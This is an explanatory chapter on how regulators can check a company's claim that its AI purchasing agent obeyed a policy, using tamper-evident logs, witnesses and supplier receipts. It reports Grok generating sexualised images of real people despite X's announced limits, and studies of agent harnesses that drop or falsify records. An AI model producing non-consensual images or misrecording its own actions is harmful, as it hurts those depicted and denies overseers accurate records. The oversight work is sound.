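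In the earlier example, only 1 per cent of enforcing companies failed to send a report, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A missing report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the regulator's confidence that a company enforced its policy from 80 to about 29 per cent, a far larger change than a report produces. But fewer than 3 per cent of companies fail to report, so the regulator will seldom learn anything this way. It would learn more by offering a cheap and trustworthy check that companies could volunteer for. A company could not pass that check merely by asserting that it had enforced its policy, so refusing the check would be stronger evidence of non-enforcement than failing to send a report.

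### What a signature adds to a report

A company that isn't enforcing its policy is almost as likely to send a signed report as an unsigned one, at least if it hasn't noticed the fault, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. The signature does establish who made the claim and exactly what it said, so the regulator can use later evidence against the company.

This can affect a company that is deciding whether to lie. The chance p that someone proves a report false depends on two things:

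p = d × c

Here d is the chance that contrary evidence emerges, such as a supplier's invoice for €7,200, and c is the chance that the regulator can then prove what the company had claimed. Without a signature, the company might say that a junior employee sent the report without permission, or that the regulator has an early draft. If such denials would succeed half the time, c is 0.5, and a signature raises it almost to 1.

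If d is 10 per cent, signing doubles p from 5 to 10 per cent. That is above the 6.7 per cent at which lying stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example, so the signature deters the company. If d is only 2 per cent, signing raises p from 1 to 2 per cent, and lying is still worthwhile. A signature is therefore most useful when outsiders have some other way of discovering the truth.

A signature can also make an honest company more careful. A director who has to sign the report personally, and could face a penalty if it is wrong, has a reason to ask finance for the payment records first. The company would then find some of the 60 unnoticed faults before sending the report. This benefit comes from the director's liability, so a server that signs reports automatically would not provide it.

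The wording of a signed claim determines how much it commits its author to. A company that signs only "the spending cap was enforced" can later say that the cap never covered orders sent by email. A more useful report would name the policy version, the period and every way the agent could place an order, and would include the hash of the log so that the company could not substitute another.

### X's limits on Grok, and Reuters' tests

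X, Elon Musk's social network, showed why the wording matters when it announced limits on Grok in January 2026. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, can create and edit images, and users had been asking it to undress women and children in photographs. On 9 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Everyone could still generate images in the separate Grok app.

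Five days later the company announced a stricter limit. It said it had introduced technical measures to prevent "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that these applied to all X users, including those who paid. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported this as meaning that people could no longer use the chatbot to create such images.

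Outsiders could test that interpretation without seeing any of xAI's records, because anyone can send Grok a request. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine of the agency's reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked the chatbot to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In many cases they also told it that the person had not consented.

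According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a reprint of the Reuters report, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also written that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had written that they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 requests (67 per cent).

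These results refute the claim that Grok could no longer make sexualised images of real people. Timing cannot explain the second round, although a few of the requests from 14 January might have reached Grok before the new measures took effect. The requests were also plain enough for other chatbots to recognise. When the reporters sent the same or nearly the same ones to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused every one.

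The results do not refute what X had announced. Its limit covered the Grok account, which replies in public posts on X, while the reporters used the chatbot. Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers, which suggests that the limit had some effect where it applied. X could have enforced its stated policy perfectly and still left users a simple way around it. It also announced further restrictions in places where such images are illegal but did not name those places, so a tester in London could not tell whether an image broke X's rule or fell outside it.

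The fall from 82 to 67 per cent may also be due to chance, which would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten even if nothing had changed and the two sets of requests were equally difficult. The reporters chose the requests, so the percentages do not show how often Grok produced such images for ordinary users. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank analysed user-generated Grok content in mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority of it showed nudity or sexual activity. That category is broader than edited photographs of real people, so the finding does not show how often users got around the limit.

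xAI could have helped by explaining what it had changed between the two rounds. Neither it nor X answered that question, and xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the reply "Legacy Media Lies". It would be tempting to treat this as the bad news that Grossman and Milgrom's result predicts, but a company can have many reasons for not answering journalists. Alphabet did not reply to Reuters either, and its chatbot had refused every request.

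## Logs that reveal tampering

Reuters could test Grok because anyone can send it a request, but only the purchasing company can place an order through its agent. The regulator therefore has to work from the company's log, which the company can rewrite. A tamper-evident log lets others detect a changed entry, although it does not prevent the change.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash. If eᵢ is entry number i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

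hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where h₀ is an agreed starting value. Suppose entry 470 of the company's 640 shows that the enforcement point let through an order for twelve desks at €7,200, and an employee later changes the price to €4,200. Anyone who recomputes the chain will get a different h₄₇₀ from the stored one. If the employee replaces h₄₇₀ too, the stored h₄₇₁ no longer fits, because it covers the old h₄₇₀. Deleting the entry or moving it also breaks the chain.

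To hide the edit, someone has to replace all 171 hashes from h₄₇₀ to h₆₄₀. The company holds the whole chain and can recompute them in well under a second. It could also delete the last forty entries, since the first 600 form a valid chain on their own.

The company therefore has to send the latest hash to someone it does not control. If it sends h₆₄₀ to the regulator on 31 March, those 32 bytes commit the company to all 640 entries. When the regulator asks for the log in December, it can recompute h₆₄₀ from the entries and compare it with the hash it received in March.

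Lodging a hash does not protect a log against changes made beforehand. A company has up to three months to alter its log if it lodges a hash every quarter, but at most an hour if it lodges one every hour.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A chain makes it awkward to check a single entry. Suppose the supplier of the forty chairs has a copy of h₆₄₀ and wants to confirm that its order is in the log. It would have to repeat every later step in the chain, so the company would have to hand over data for every later entry. With a million entries, the check could take a million steps.

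A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes this check much cheaper. It hashes the entries separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For eight purchasing entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                      root
           ┌───────────┴───────────┐
         H1234                   H5678
     ┌─────┴─────┐           ┌─────┴─────┐
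    H12         H34         H56         H78
  ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐
  H1    H2    H3    H4    H5    H6    H7    H8
  e1    e2    e3    e4    e5    e6    e7    e8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs of website certificates. A log puts a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them together. Otherwise someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

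Let e3 be the order for chairs. The company gives the supplier the entry and three hashes, H4, H12 and H5678. The supplier then calculates

H3 = Hash(0 ‖ e3)

H34 = Hash(1 ‖ H3 ‖ H4)

H1234 = Hash(1 ‖ H12 ‖ H34)

root = Hash(1 ‖ H1234 ‖ H5678)

If the result matches the root the company lodged, the order is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. A false entry would pass only if the company could find two inputs with the same hash. The supplier doesn't see the other seven entries, though it could test guesses about e4 against H4.

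Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. The company's 640 entries need at most ten hashes, and a million entries need about twenty, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes.

### Checking that a log has only grown

When the company lodges a new root, the regulator needs a consistency proof to check that the old entries are unchanged. Comparing the two roots isn't enough, because they always differ, even if the company has only added entries.

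Suppose the regulator received a root when the log had six entries and another when it had eight. The company sends it H1234, H56 and H78. From these the regulator calculates both roots:

old root = Hash(1 ‖ H1234 ‖ H56)

new root = Hash(1 ‖ H1234 ‖ Hash(1 ‖ H56 ‖ H78))

Both calculations use the same H1234 and H56, which cover the first six entries. If the company had edited the order for chairs in the meantime, it would need one value of H1234 to produce the old root and a different value to produce the new root, so no single set of hashes would pass both checks.

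Laurie and colleagues state that such a proof, for a log that now has n entries, contains at most log₂ n, rounded up, plus one hashes. A regulator could therefore use at most 21 hashes to check that a log of a million entries had only been added to since the regulator's last visit, without reading any entries.

### Different logs for different readers

A company could satisfy all these checks and still deceive the regulator with a split view, which means keeping two logs and showing them to different readers. The first log contains the order for desks at €7,200, and the company uses it to give the desk supplier an inclusion proof. The second omits the order, and the company shows it to the regulator. Each log only grows, so both readers receive valid proofs for as long as the company keeps up the deception.

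The method in the 2021 specification doesn't detect a log that shows different clients inconsistent versions of itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work.

The supplier and the regulator could discover the split view by comparing roots. If the company signed both roots, they also have proof of misconduct, because an honest log can have only one root for a given number of entries. But they may never have heard of each other, so someone else has to compare the roots for them.

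A witness is a party outside the company's control that stores or co-signs a fingerprint of the log, called its root. Each time the log grows, the company sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof from the last root the witness signed. The witness checks the proof, then signs and stores the new root. If the supplier and the regulator accept only roots with the witness's signature, the company cannot maintain two logs, because an honest witness will sign roots from only one.

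The company might bribe or deceive one witness, so verifiers can require several signatures. Suppose there are n witnesses and verifiers accept a root with t signatures. Two conflicting roots need 2t signatures between them, and each honest witness signs at most one of the two. The company therefore needs the help of at least

2t − n

dishonest witnesses. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, it needs three. If the requirement is only two, the company needs none, because it can show one log to two of the witnesses and the other log to two more.

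Witnesses see only hashes and proofs, so the company's purchases stay confidential, but the witnesses cannot judge whether an entry is true. Verifiers should also check the date of the latest signed root, because a company could otherwise keep showing the regulator a genuine root from February, before the order for desks.

How much witnesses help the regulator depends on how companies hide their failures. In the earlier calculation, nine in ten companies that did not enforce their cap had logs that hid the failure, and a passed inspection left the regulator 81.5 per cent confident. Suppose a third of those logs looked clean only because someone had edited them later, and witnesses now make such edits detectable. The share of logs that hide the failure falls from 90 to 60 per cent. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.61 ≈ 1.56 and raises the regulator's confidence from 80 to about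 86 per cent. The improvement is modest because witnesses cannot detect entries that were wrong from the start or that the company never wrote.

### Certificate authorities after DigiNotar

Website certificates are the main precedent for using public logs to check claims of this kind. A browser accepts certificates from any certification authority on its list, so one careless authority can endanger a site that has never dealt with it.

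A certificate authority is supposed to check that an applicant controls a site before issuing a certificate for it. An authority that says it always does this is making an enforcement claim. For years, the main evidence for such claims was the authority's own procedures and periodic outside audits.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed audits. In 2011 intruders broke in and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates (Cloudflare, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). The signatures were genuine, so browsers had no reason to reject the certificates. The owners of the affected sites had no complete public list to check for certificates they had not requested.

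The breach prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, which makes certificates public in Merkle tree logs run by several independent organisations. It works in four steps:

1. The authority submits a certificate to a log. Anyone else who comes across a certificate may submit it too.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to including the certificate.
3. The website presents the timestamp along with its certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate unless at least two logs have recorded it.
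4. Site owners search the logs for certificates that name their sites.

Anyone who holds a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log cannot provide one, the timestamp is evidence against the log.

An authority can still issue a false certificate under this system, but most browsers will reject it unless it appears in a public log. This gives authorities a strong reason to log every certificate. Version 2.0 of the specification is still experimental, although browsers have enforced the basic idea for years.

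### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Someone with a matching private key who could also intercept a user's traffic might have impersonated the service. The logs recorded the certificates, but the people reading the logs missed them, and the case did not come to light until September 2025.

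The certificates were easy to recognise as improper because they named an invented organisation, "TEST D.D.", and most of the domain names in them did not exist. Fina had submitted them to public logs, but nobody objected publicly until 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve without telling Cloudflare, five of them within 33 minutes of issue. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) told a public Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report* that the other three were still valid.

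Cloudflare had less excuse than most for missing these certificates, because it runs certificate logs and a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. It admits to three failures. The service did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare had too many names and certificates to review by hand, and it had not built adequate filters. Because of the resulting noise, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. Its staff also misjudged two outside reports before responding to a third.

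Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not rule this out because it would not have been able to detect some forms of interception. Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and had since been destroyed. The public log had exposed the certificates, but Cloudflare had no way to verify Fina's account of why it issued them or what happened to the keys.

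Cloudflare was also lucky that the certificates were in the logs at all. Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs and any of those programs that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. The danger was limited because Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not include Fina on their default lists of trusted authorities, although Microsoft did.

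Fewer people would have a reason to check a log of purchases than a log of certificates. The owner of a website has a strong reason to look for false certificates and can recognise one by the name on it. The desk supplier has no reason to look for orders above €5,000, even if the company lets it see the log. The company will also want to keep its purchases confidential, so the public may see only hashes, which nobody can search for violations. The regulator would have to appoint someone to read the entries and give them access.

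### A standard for logs of signed statements

The IETF has generalised Certificate Transparency to other kinds of statement in a system called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The IETF published this architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of its standards track. The use cases come from software supply chains, such as a manufacturer's list of a program's components, but the format accepts any kind of content.

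Suppose that each evening the purchasing company signs a statement containing the root of its log. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature, adds the statement to its own log and returns a signed inclusion proof, called a receipt. One example receipt in the standard, for the last of eight entries, contains three hashes, as in the tree above. The regulator can check a receipt without contacting the service if it knows and trusts the service's key. If the statement is confidential, the company can register a hash of it instead.

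The service has its own policy for which statements it accepts. The standard requires it to record each version of that policy in its log, apply the most recently recorded version, and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. The purchasing company could copy part of this arrangement by registering version 3 of its rules before 1 January. It could not then substitute a more lenient text after an embarrassing order, but proving that the enforcement point ran version 3 would require evidence about the software itself.

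Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registering a statement, like signing it, does not make it true, and that a signer may register some statements but not others. They therefore advise recipients to reject statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

The standard also requires that everyone with access to a service's log sees the same sequence of statements. It calls showing different sequences to different people "equivocation", and lets each service choose how to prevent it, for example with trusted hardware or by having several parties agree on each new state of the log.

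As an exception, a service whose signing key is stolen may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. Services need some way to recover from a theft, but a dishonest one could invent a theft to remove an inconvenient statement. A witness that had kept the earlier roots would notice the rollback, though it could not tell whether the theft was real.

### Recording an agent's session

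SCITT does not specify what a record of an agent's work should contain. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format. A record identifies the model and lists the messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and, where available, the model's written reasoning. It can also name the recording software, so that a verifier can tell whether the agent recorded itself. The operator signs the record and can register it with a SCITT service.

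The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. The first version appeared in February 2026, and Birkholz, Heldt and Steele published a second on 31 August. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists three other drafts that build on it or cite it, including an architecture for auditing how agents delegate work and a "Witnessed Execution Protocol". Engineers are evidently interested in the problem but have not settled on a solution.

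The three engineers claimed more in their promotional slides for an IETF meeting than in the February draft of the proposal. In the slides, they promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" and listed non-repudiation among the benefits of digital signatures. In the draft, they warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, and that non-repudiation requires something beyond a signature, such as a transparency service or outside witnesses.

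The draft requires software that builds a record during a session to sign it only at the end or at fixed checkpoints. If a purchasing agent ran all day with a single checkpoint in the evening, the operator would have hours to alter the record of the morning's orders. The signer also supplies the dates in the record, so a verifier who doubts them needs an outside timestamp.

Privacy law complicates long-term storage because an agent's session may contain personal data that the company later has to delete. The draft suggests keeping hashes that allow verification after the content is gone. In the tree of eight entries, the company could delete the text of e3 and keep H3, and every proof for the other entries would still work, but nobody could read e3. A company could abuse this by deleting the order for desks and citing an employee's privacy, so a regulator might want the witness or another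 outsider to hold an encrypted copy until the investigation period ends.

### Witnesses for a company's gateway

Some vendors are now building these ideas into gateways, the software that passes an agent's requests to other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, Traefik Labs has announced a product that uses a policy engine to check whether each request is allowed, enforces the decision and records both approvals and refusals. The company planned to make it generally available by 30 September 2026. The details that follow come from Traefik, not from an independent test.

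The gateway commits fingerprints of its logs to a transparency log. A separately administered witness keeps a signed checkpoint, which serves the same purpose as the root in the earlier examples, and confirms that each later checkpoint extends it. The witness never receives the requests. Traefik's founder, Emile Vauge, says this lets an auditor challenge a rewritten history even if the operator controls both the log and its signing key.

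That claim is plausible for entries the witness has already covered, since it follows from how consistency proofs work. Its value to a regulator depends on who runs the witness. Traefik says customers can assign that role to an auditor or to their own separate risk team. The risk team would be a good check on an IT employee who wanted to hide the order for desks, but the company's directors could tell the team to discard its old checkpoints and sign a new history.

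The gateway's record also covers only what happens at the gateway. Traefik says that the systems behind it remain responsible for carrying out transactions correctly, and that a full investigation needs their records as well. If the ordering software ignored a refusal and bought the €7,200 printer anyway, the entry would still be marked "blocked", and the witness would protect that entry from tampering.

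## Missing entries, and records signed by the other side

An outside witness can show that a company has not changed its log since a certain date, but not that the log was complete, meaning that it included every action it should have. Brian Kuan describes a version of this limit in the documentation for halo-record, his open-source tool for recording what agents do. The tool writes one record for every tool call, model call, data access or approval, and links the records in a hash chain. Kuan warns that whoever runs the recorder can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain, or never write a record in the first place, and the chain will still be consistent.

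Kuan proposes a witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. He presents this as a way to prove completeness, but although the witness would expose a later deletion, it would not detect a record that was never written. If the purchasing company's software never wrote an entry for the order of twelve desks at €7,200, the witness would store an accurate count of 640 entries, even though there were 641 orders.

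Zhao proves that no test of the log alone can close this gap. Two different histories of the same quarter could leave identical logs. In one, the agent placed only the logged orders, all of which complied with the policy. In the other, it also ordered the desks, and nothing recorded that order. Any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a rule that never errs can only answer "undecidable".

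### Never written, withheld, or outside the system

An order can be missing from the regulator's copy of the log for three reasons.

An entry may be missing because the software never wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens without any dishonesty. The paper studied harnesses, the programs that call tools on a language model's behalf and also record what happened. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model returns several at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole response and tells the model to retry with one, but it records neither the response nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in them revealed a gap. Most harnesses kept better records. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those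 came from SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues also made another harness, aider, falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the record, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not produced. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The company may have written the entry but withheld it from the regulator. For example, it might run the agent on three servers, each with its own log, and hand over only two of the logs. If a witness holds a count for every server, the regulator can ask for the missing log. This doesn't work if the company never told the witness about the third server.

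Or the order may have been placed outside the system, like the purchases by the branch office whose agent head office didn't know about. A better recorder at head office will not capture those purchases.

A log can also contain the entry but lack important details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures the two problems separately, as coverage (whether an action appears at all) and fidelity (whether enough fields are kept to reconstruct it). An entry that gives the supplier and date of the desk order but not its price improves the log's coverage but can't be used to check a spending cap.

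### Writing the entry before the order goes out

Entries are less likely to go missing if the software cannot act without writing one. Keita and Homan include completeness in their definition of agent non-repudiation, and say that it holds "by construction" when no path through the software lets an action take effect before its entry is in the record. When the purchasing agent tries to send an order, a recording component adds the entry to the hash chain before releasing the order, and does not release the order if it cannot write the entry.

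Merely instructing the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this definition, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause it to act without recording the action.

In Keita and Homan's design, an outside service signs the list of designated actions before the session starts, so the company cannot shorten it after an embarrassing order. An order sent by a route not on the list, such as email, still leaves no entry.

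If the component writes the entry before sending the order and the network fails in between, the log will contain an order that no supplier received. The component should therefore add a second entry with the outcome, so that the log doesn't overstate what the company bought.

The regulator also has to know that the recording component was in place, because the company could run a second copy of the agent without it. Keita and Homan acknowledge the same weakness in their scheme for scientific experiments, which cannot detect runs made entirely outside the recorder. They add that a compromised operating system can feed the recorder false information, and that anyone who steals the outside service's signing key can produce valid signatures for anything. Completeness by construction therefore strongly protects a company that wants a full record of its own agent, but it protects a regulator much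 less unless there is separate evidence about which software ran.

### Receipts signed by the supplier

The supplier of the desks has a record of the order whatever the company's software did. Computer scientists have long used the other side's records in this way. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose members may not trust each other. The system keeps a secure record of the messages each computer sends and receives. If a computer misbehaves and a correctly working one observes the effects, the system eventually detects the fault and links it to the computer responsible. A correctly working computer can also defend itself against false accusations.

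Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, applies a similar idea to agents. His protocol, Sello, has the service that receives an agent's request sign a receipt for it. He designed it for an owner who does not trust the operator of the agent, such as a company whose purchasing agent runs on a vendor's machines. For an order of desks, it works as follows:

1. The company gives the agent an authorisation token, a signed file that permits it to place orders. The token contains the company's public encryption key.
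2. The agent sends the order and the token to the supplier. The supplier checks the signature on the token and takes the encryption key from it.
3. The supplier accepts or refuses the order. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and of its own reply.
4. The supplier encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key. A hash of the token stays readable on the outside.
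5. The supplier submits the receipt to a public Merkle log, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. The company later searches the log for the hash of its token. For each receipt it finds, it checks the inclusion proof, looks up the supplier's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

The vendor cannot forge a receipt because it lacks the supplier's signing key, and it cannot read one because it lacks the company's decryption key. The signature on the token prevents a compromised agent from telling the supplier to use an attacker's encryption key, which would leave the company unable to read its own receipts.

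Figuera also addresses backdating after a key theft. A thief with the supplier's signing key can write any date into a receipt but cannot choose when the public log records it. Sello therefore compares the log's time, not the date on the receipt, with the date the supplier revoked the key. Forged receipts that reach the log between the theft and the revocation still pass this check.

Receipts require little computation. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28 milliseconds. A signed receipt is 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude network delay, but the supplier can send the receipt after it has answered the agent.

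Figuera acknowledges that if the agent orders from a supplier that does not issue receipts, Sello's log will contain no record of it, and the company cannot tell whether the agent placed an order. He suggests that designated services could issue a signed message every few seconds during a session, so that a gap would be noticeable. However, an operator could block those messages too, and Figuera has not built this feature.

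Another gap is that a supplier colluding with the vendor can sign a receipt for an order that never happened, or fail to sign one for an order that did. A false receipt is easier to spot if a real order would also have produced receipts from other parties, such as a delivery firm and a payment service.

The log's operator can also return an incomplete answer. If it holds twenty receipts for a token and returns ten, all ten will pass every check. Figuera lists three remedies: the operator could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the company could download the whole log and search it itself, or suppliers could submit each receipt to several logs. The first version of Sello does not guarantee complete results, and it had no adopters when Figuera wrote.

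The regulator faces a further difficulty because Sello encrypts receipts to the company that the regulator wants to check. The company could decrypt forty receipts and withhold the forty-first. A regulator that knew the token could count the receipts, since the token's hash is public, but the company might have another token it had not disclosed. Figuera sketches a version in which the supplier also encrypts each receipt to a regulator's key. Even then, a receipt contains only a hash of the order, so the regulator would learn the price only if the supplier put it in an optional field or somebody produced the order.

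### Facts signed before the order

A receipt arrives after the order, when the money may already be gone. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes collecting outside signatures beforehand. The agent may plan freely but cannot carry out designated actions itself. It tells a central checking service, the hub, what it intends to do, and the hub issues a random identifier and lists the facts that must be confirmed. The agent then collects a signed statement of each fact from the institution responsible for it. The hub verifies the signatures, checks that every statement carries the right identifier and has not expired, and applies the policy. It refuses the action unless the policy permits it. In the paper's medical example, an agent needs separate confirmations from the patient records system, a drug-interaction service and the licensing authority before it can prescribe a controlled drug.

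A purchasing company could require the supplier to sign a quotation for twelve desks at €7,200 in total, with a specific identifier and valid until 12:05. The agent could then no longer get past the cap by entering €600, the price of one desk. It also couldn't present an earlier quotation for a single desk, because the identifier would not match.

This gives the enforcement point better inputs, but the log may still be incomplete because an agent with another way to order desks can avoid the hub. Suppliers could close much of this gap. In one variant of the design, the hub issues a signed permission for each approved action. If suppliers refused every order without one, orders that bypassed the hub would fail, and the hub would have an entry for every order that succeeded. This requires every supplier the agent might use to cooperate.

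The paper acknowledges that signed statements can still be false. A supplier could quote €4,900 for the desks and invoice the other €2,300 later as "delivery". A fact can also change between the check and the action, as when an authority revokes a licence. Short expiry times reduce this risk but do not remove it. An agent can also still split a forbidden purchase into permitted ones. Collecting several signatures takes time and money, so the method suits prescriptions and large purchases better than small orders such as pens.

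### Forty orders and forty-one receipts

Once the company and its suppliers have separate records, the regulator can reconcile them, which means matching them order by order and looking for differences. Suppose the agent's log for one week in March lists 40 orders that went out, and the regulator obtains 41 receipts from suppliers. Let L be the set of orders in the log and S the set of orders with receipts. Then

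(receipts without an entry) − (entries without a receipt) = |S| − |L| = 41 − 40 = 1

At least one receipt therefore has no entry. There could be more, for example four receipts without entries and three entries without receipts. The same kind of mismatch could have existed even if both totals had been 40, so the regulator has to match individual orders.

The comparison also has to check entries against receipts and receipts against entries. Zhao points out that auditing standards distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event). If an entry has no receipt, its occurrence is in question, since the order may never have reached the supplier or someone may have invented the entry. A receipt without an entry means the records may be incomplete.

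Suppose 40 orders match their receipts, and one receipt, for twelve desks at €7,200, has no matching order. There are several possible explanations, and the regulator needs other records to choose between them.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the order by a route that avoids the enforcement point | The supplier's copy of the message, which shows how it arrived |
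| The order passed through the enforcement point, but the software failed to log it | The enforcement point's error reports |
| The software logged the order and someone deleted the entry | A count and hash that a witness stored before the deletion |
| An employee placed the order through the agent's account | Login records |
| The supplier issued a false or duplicate receipt | The delivery note and the bank payment |

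If the receipt is genuine and the agent sent the order, the company's claim to have enforced its cap is false, and the regulator does not need to know why the entry is missing. The company also can no longer use the log to prove that the agent sent no other orders, because whatever caused this entry to be missing may have affected others. An unlogged order for €300 of paper would make the log just as incomplete, but it would not have broken the cap.

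The mismatch does not show that anyone meant to hide the order, or even that the agent placed it. Similarly, in Zhao's invented example of the agent that emails documents, the agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments and the mail gateway's log lists four. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao leaves open who sent it until another record, such as an identifier for the program that sent it, shows who did.

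A perfect match would provide no evidence about orders the enforcement point blocked, because no supplier received them. It also would not reveal an order that the agent placed with a supplier that issues no receipts, or one that both the company and the supplier left out of their records.

How much this matters depends on whether entries go missing by accident. Suppose suppliers issue receipts for 60 per cent of the agent's orders, and the regulator checks that each receipt has an entry in the log. If a fault drops one order at random, there is a 40 per cent chance that the order has no receipt and the check misses it. If the fault drops three, the chance that the check misses all of them is

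0.4³ = 0.064

or 6.4 per cent. A company that wanted to hide an order would choose a supplier that issues no receipts, and the check would miss it every time. Under Zhao's strict rule, a match with incomplete coverage never supports the company's claim. A regulator that thinks in probabilities can still give it some weight, mostly as evidence against accidental gaps.

Experiments by Dai and colleagues show that a second record can expose alterations to the first. They kept an outside ledger of the messages between harness and model and of the processes the agent started, and mechanically compared it with the harness's own record in both directions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, groups of three human readers, who read carefully and decided by majority,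 recognised only 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered ones.

The operator of the experiment also controlled that ledger, so a dishonest operator could have rewritten it. But the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A purchasing company that uses an outside model may therefore have a second record of its model calls without having arranged for one. The provider's copies could show that the model produced an order for twelve desks, but not whether the order was sent.

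### Why a supplier would sign, and who could require it

Figuera thinks services might one day issue receipts because a law requires them, because payment systems won't settle transactions without them, or because customers pay more to services that provide them. Requiring receipts for payment looks the most practical option for purchases. If the company paid only invoices that came with a signed receipt, suppliers would soon start issuing them.

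But the company would set that condition, and a company that wanted to hide an order would not insist on a receipt for it. The supplier wants to keep its customer, so it would have little reason to object to the missing receipt. Their contract can protect the company if the supplier is dishonest, but the regulator needs a requirement from outside the contract to guard against a dishonest company.

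Suppliers already send invoices because they want to be paid, and these invoices are a useful record that requires no new protocol. For purchases, the regulator may therefore need access to existing records more than a new kind of receipt. Signed receipts would add more where no money changes hands, for example when an agent reads customer files held by another company.

Commercial pressure so far has mostly concerned tampering. In Help Net Security's August 2026 article *Halo-record*, Kuan says vendors adopt his tool because "it closes deals". He adds that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logs and that insurers have begun to ask about them. Kuan has an interest in that demand because he plans to sell a hosted witness service, and he admits most adopters are still engineers and researchers trying the tool out. A vendor could meet a requirement for tamper-evident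 logs even if its software failed to record some actions.

Official guidance also focuses on the side that runs the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build the logging and deployers to protect the logs. When agents from several organisations work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records coherent. It gives no such task to the services that receive the agents' requests.

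The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, the duty applies from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An agent that buys office furniture would probably not count as high-risk.

Zhao proposes that guidance should require every deployment to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The second record should contain only the fields needed for the check, to limit the exposure of confidential data. Buyers of agents can ask for similar terms in a contract, which would identify a record that the agent does not write and state whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it.

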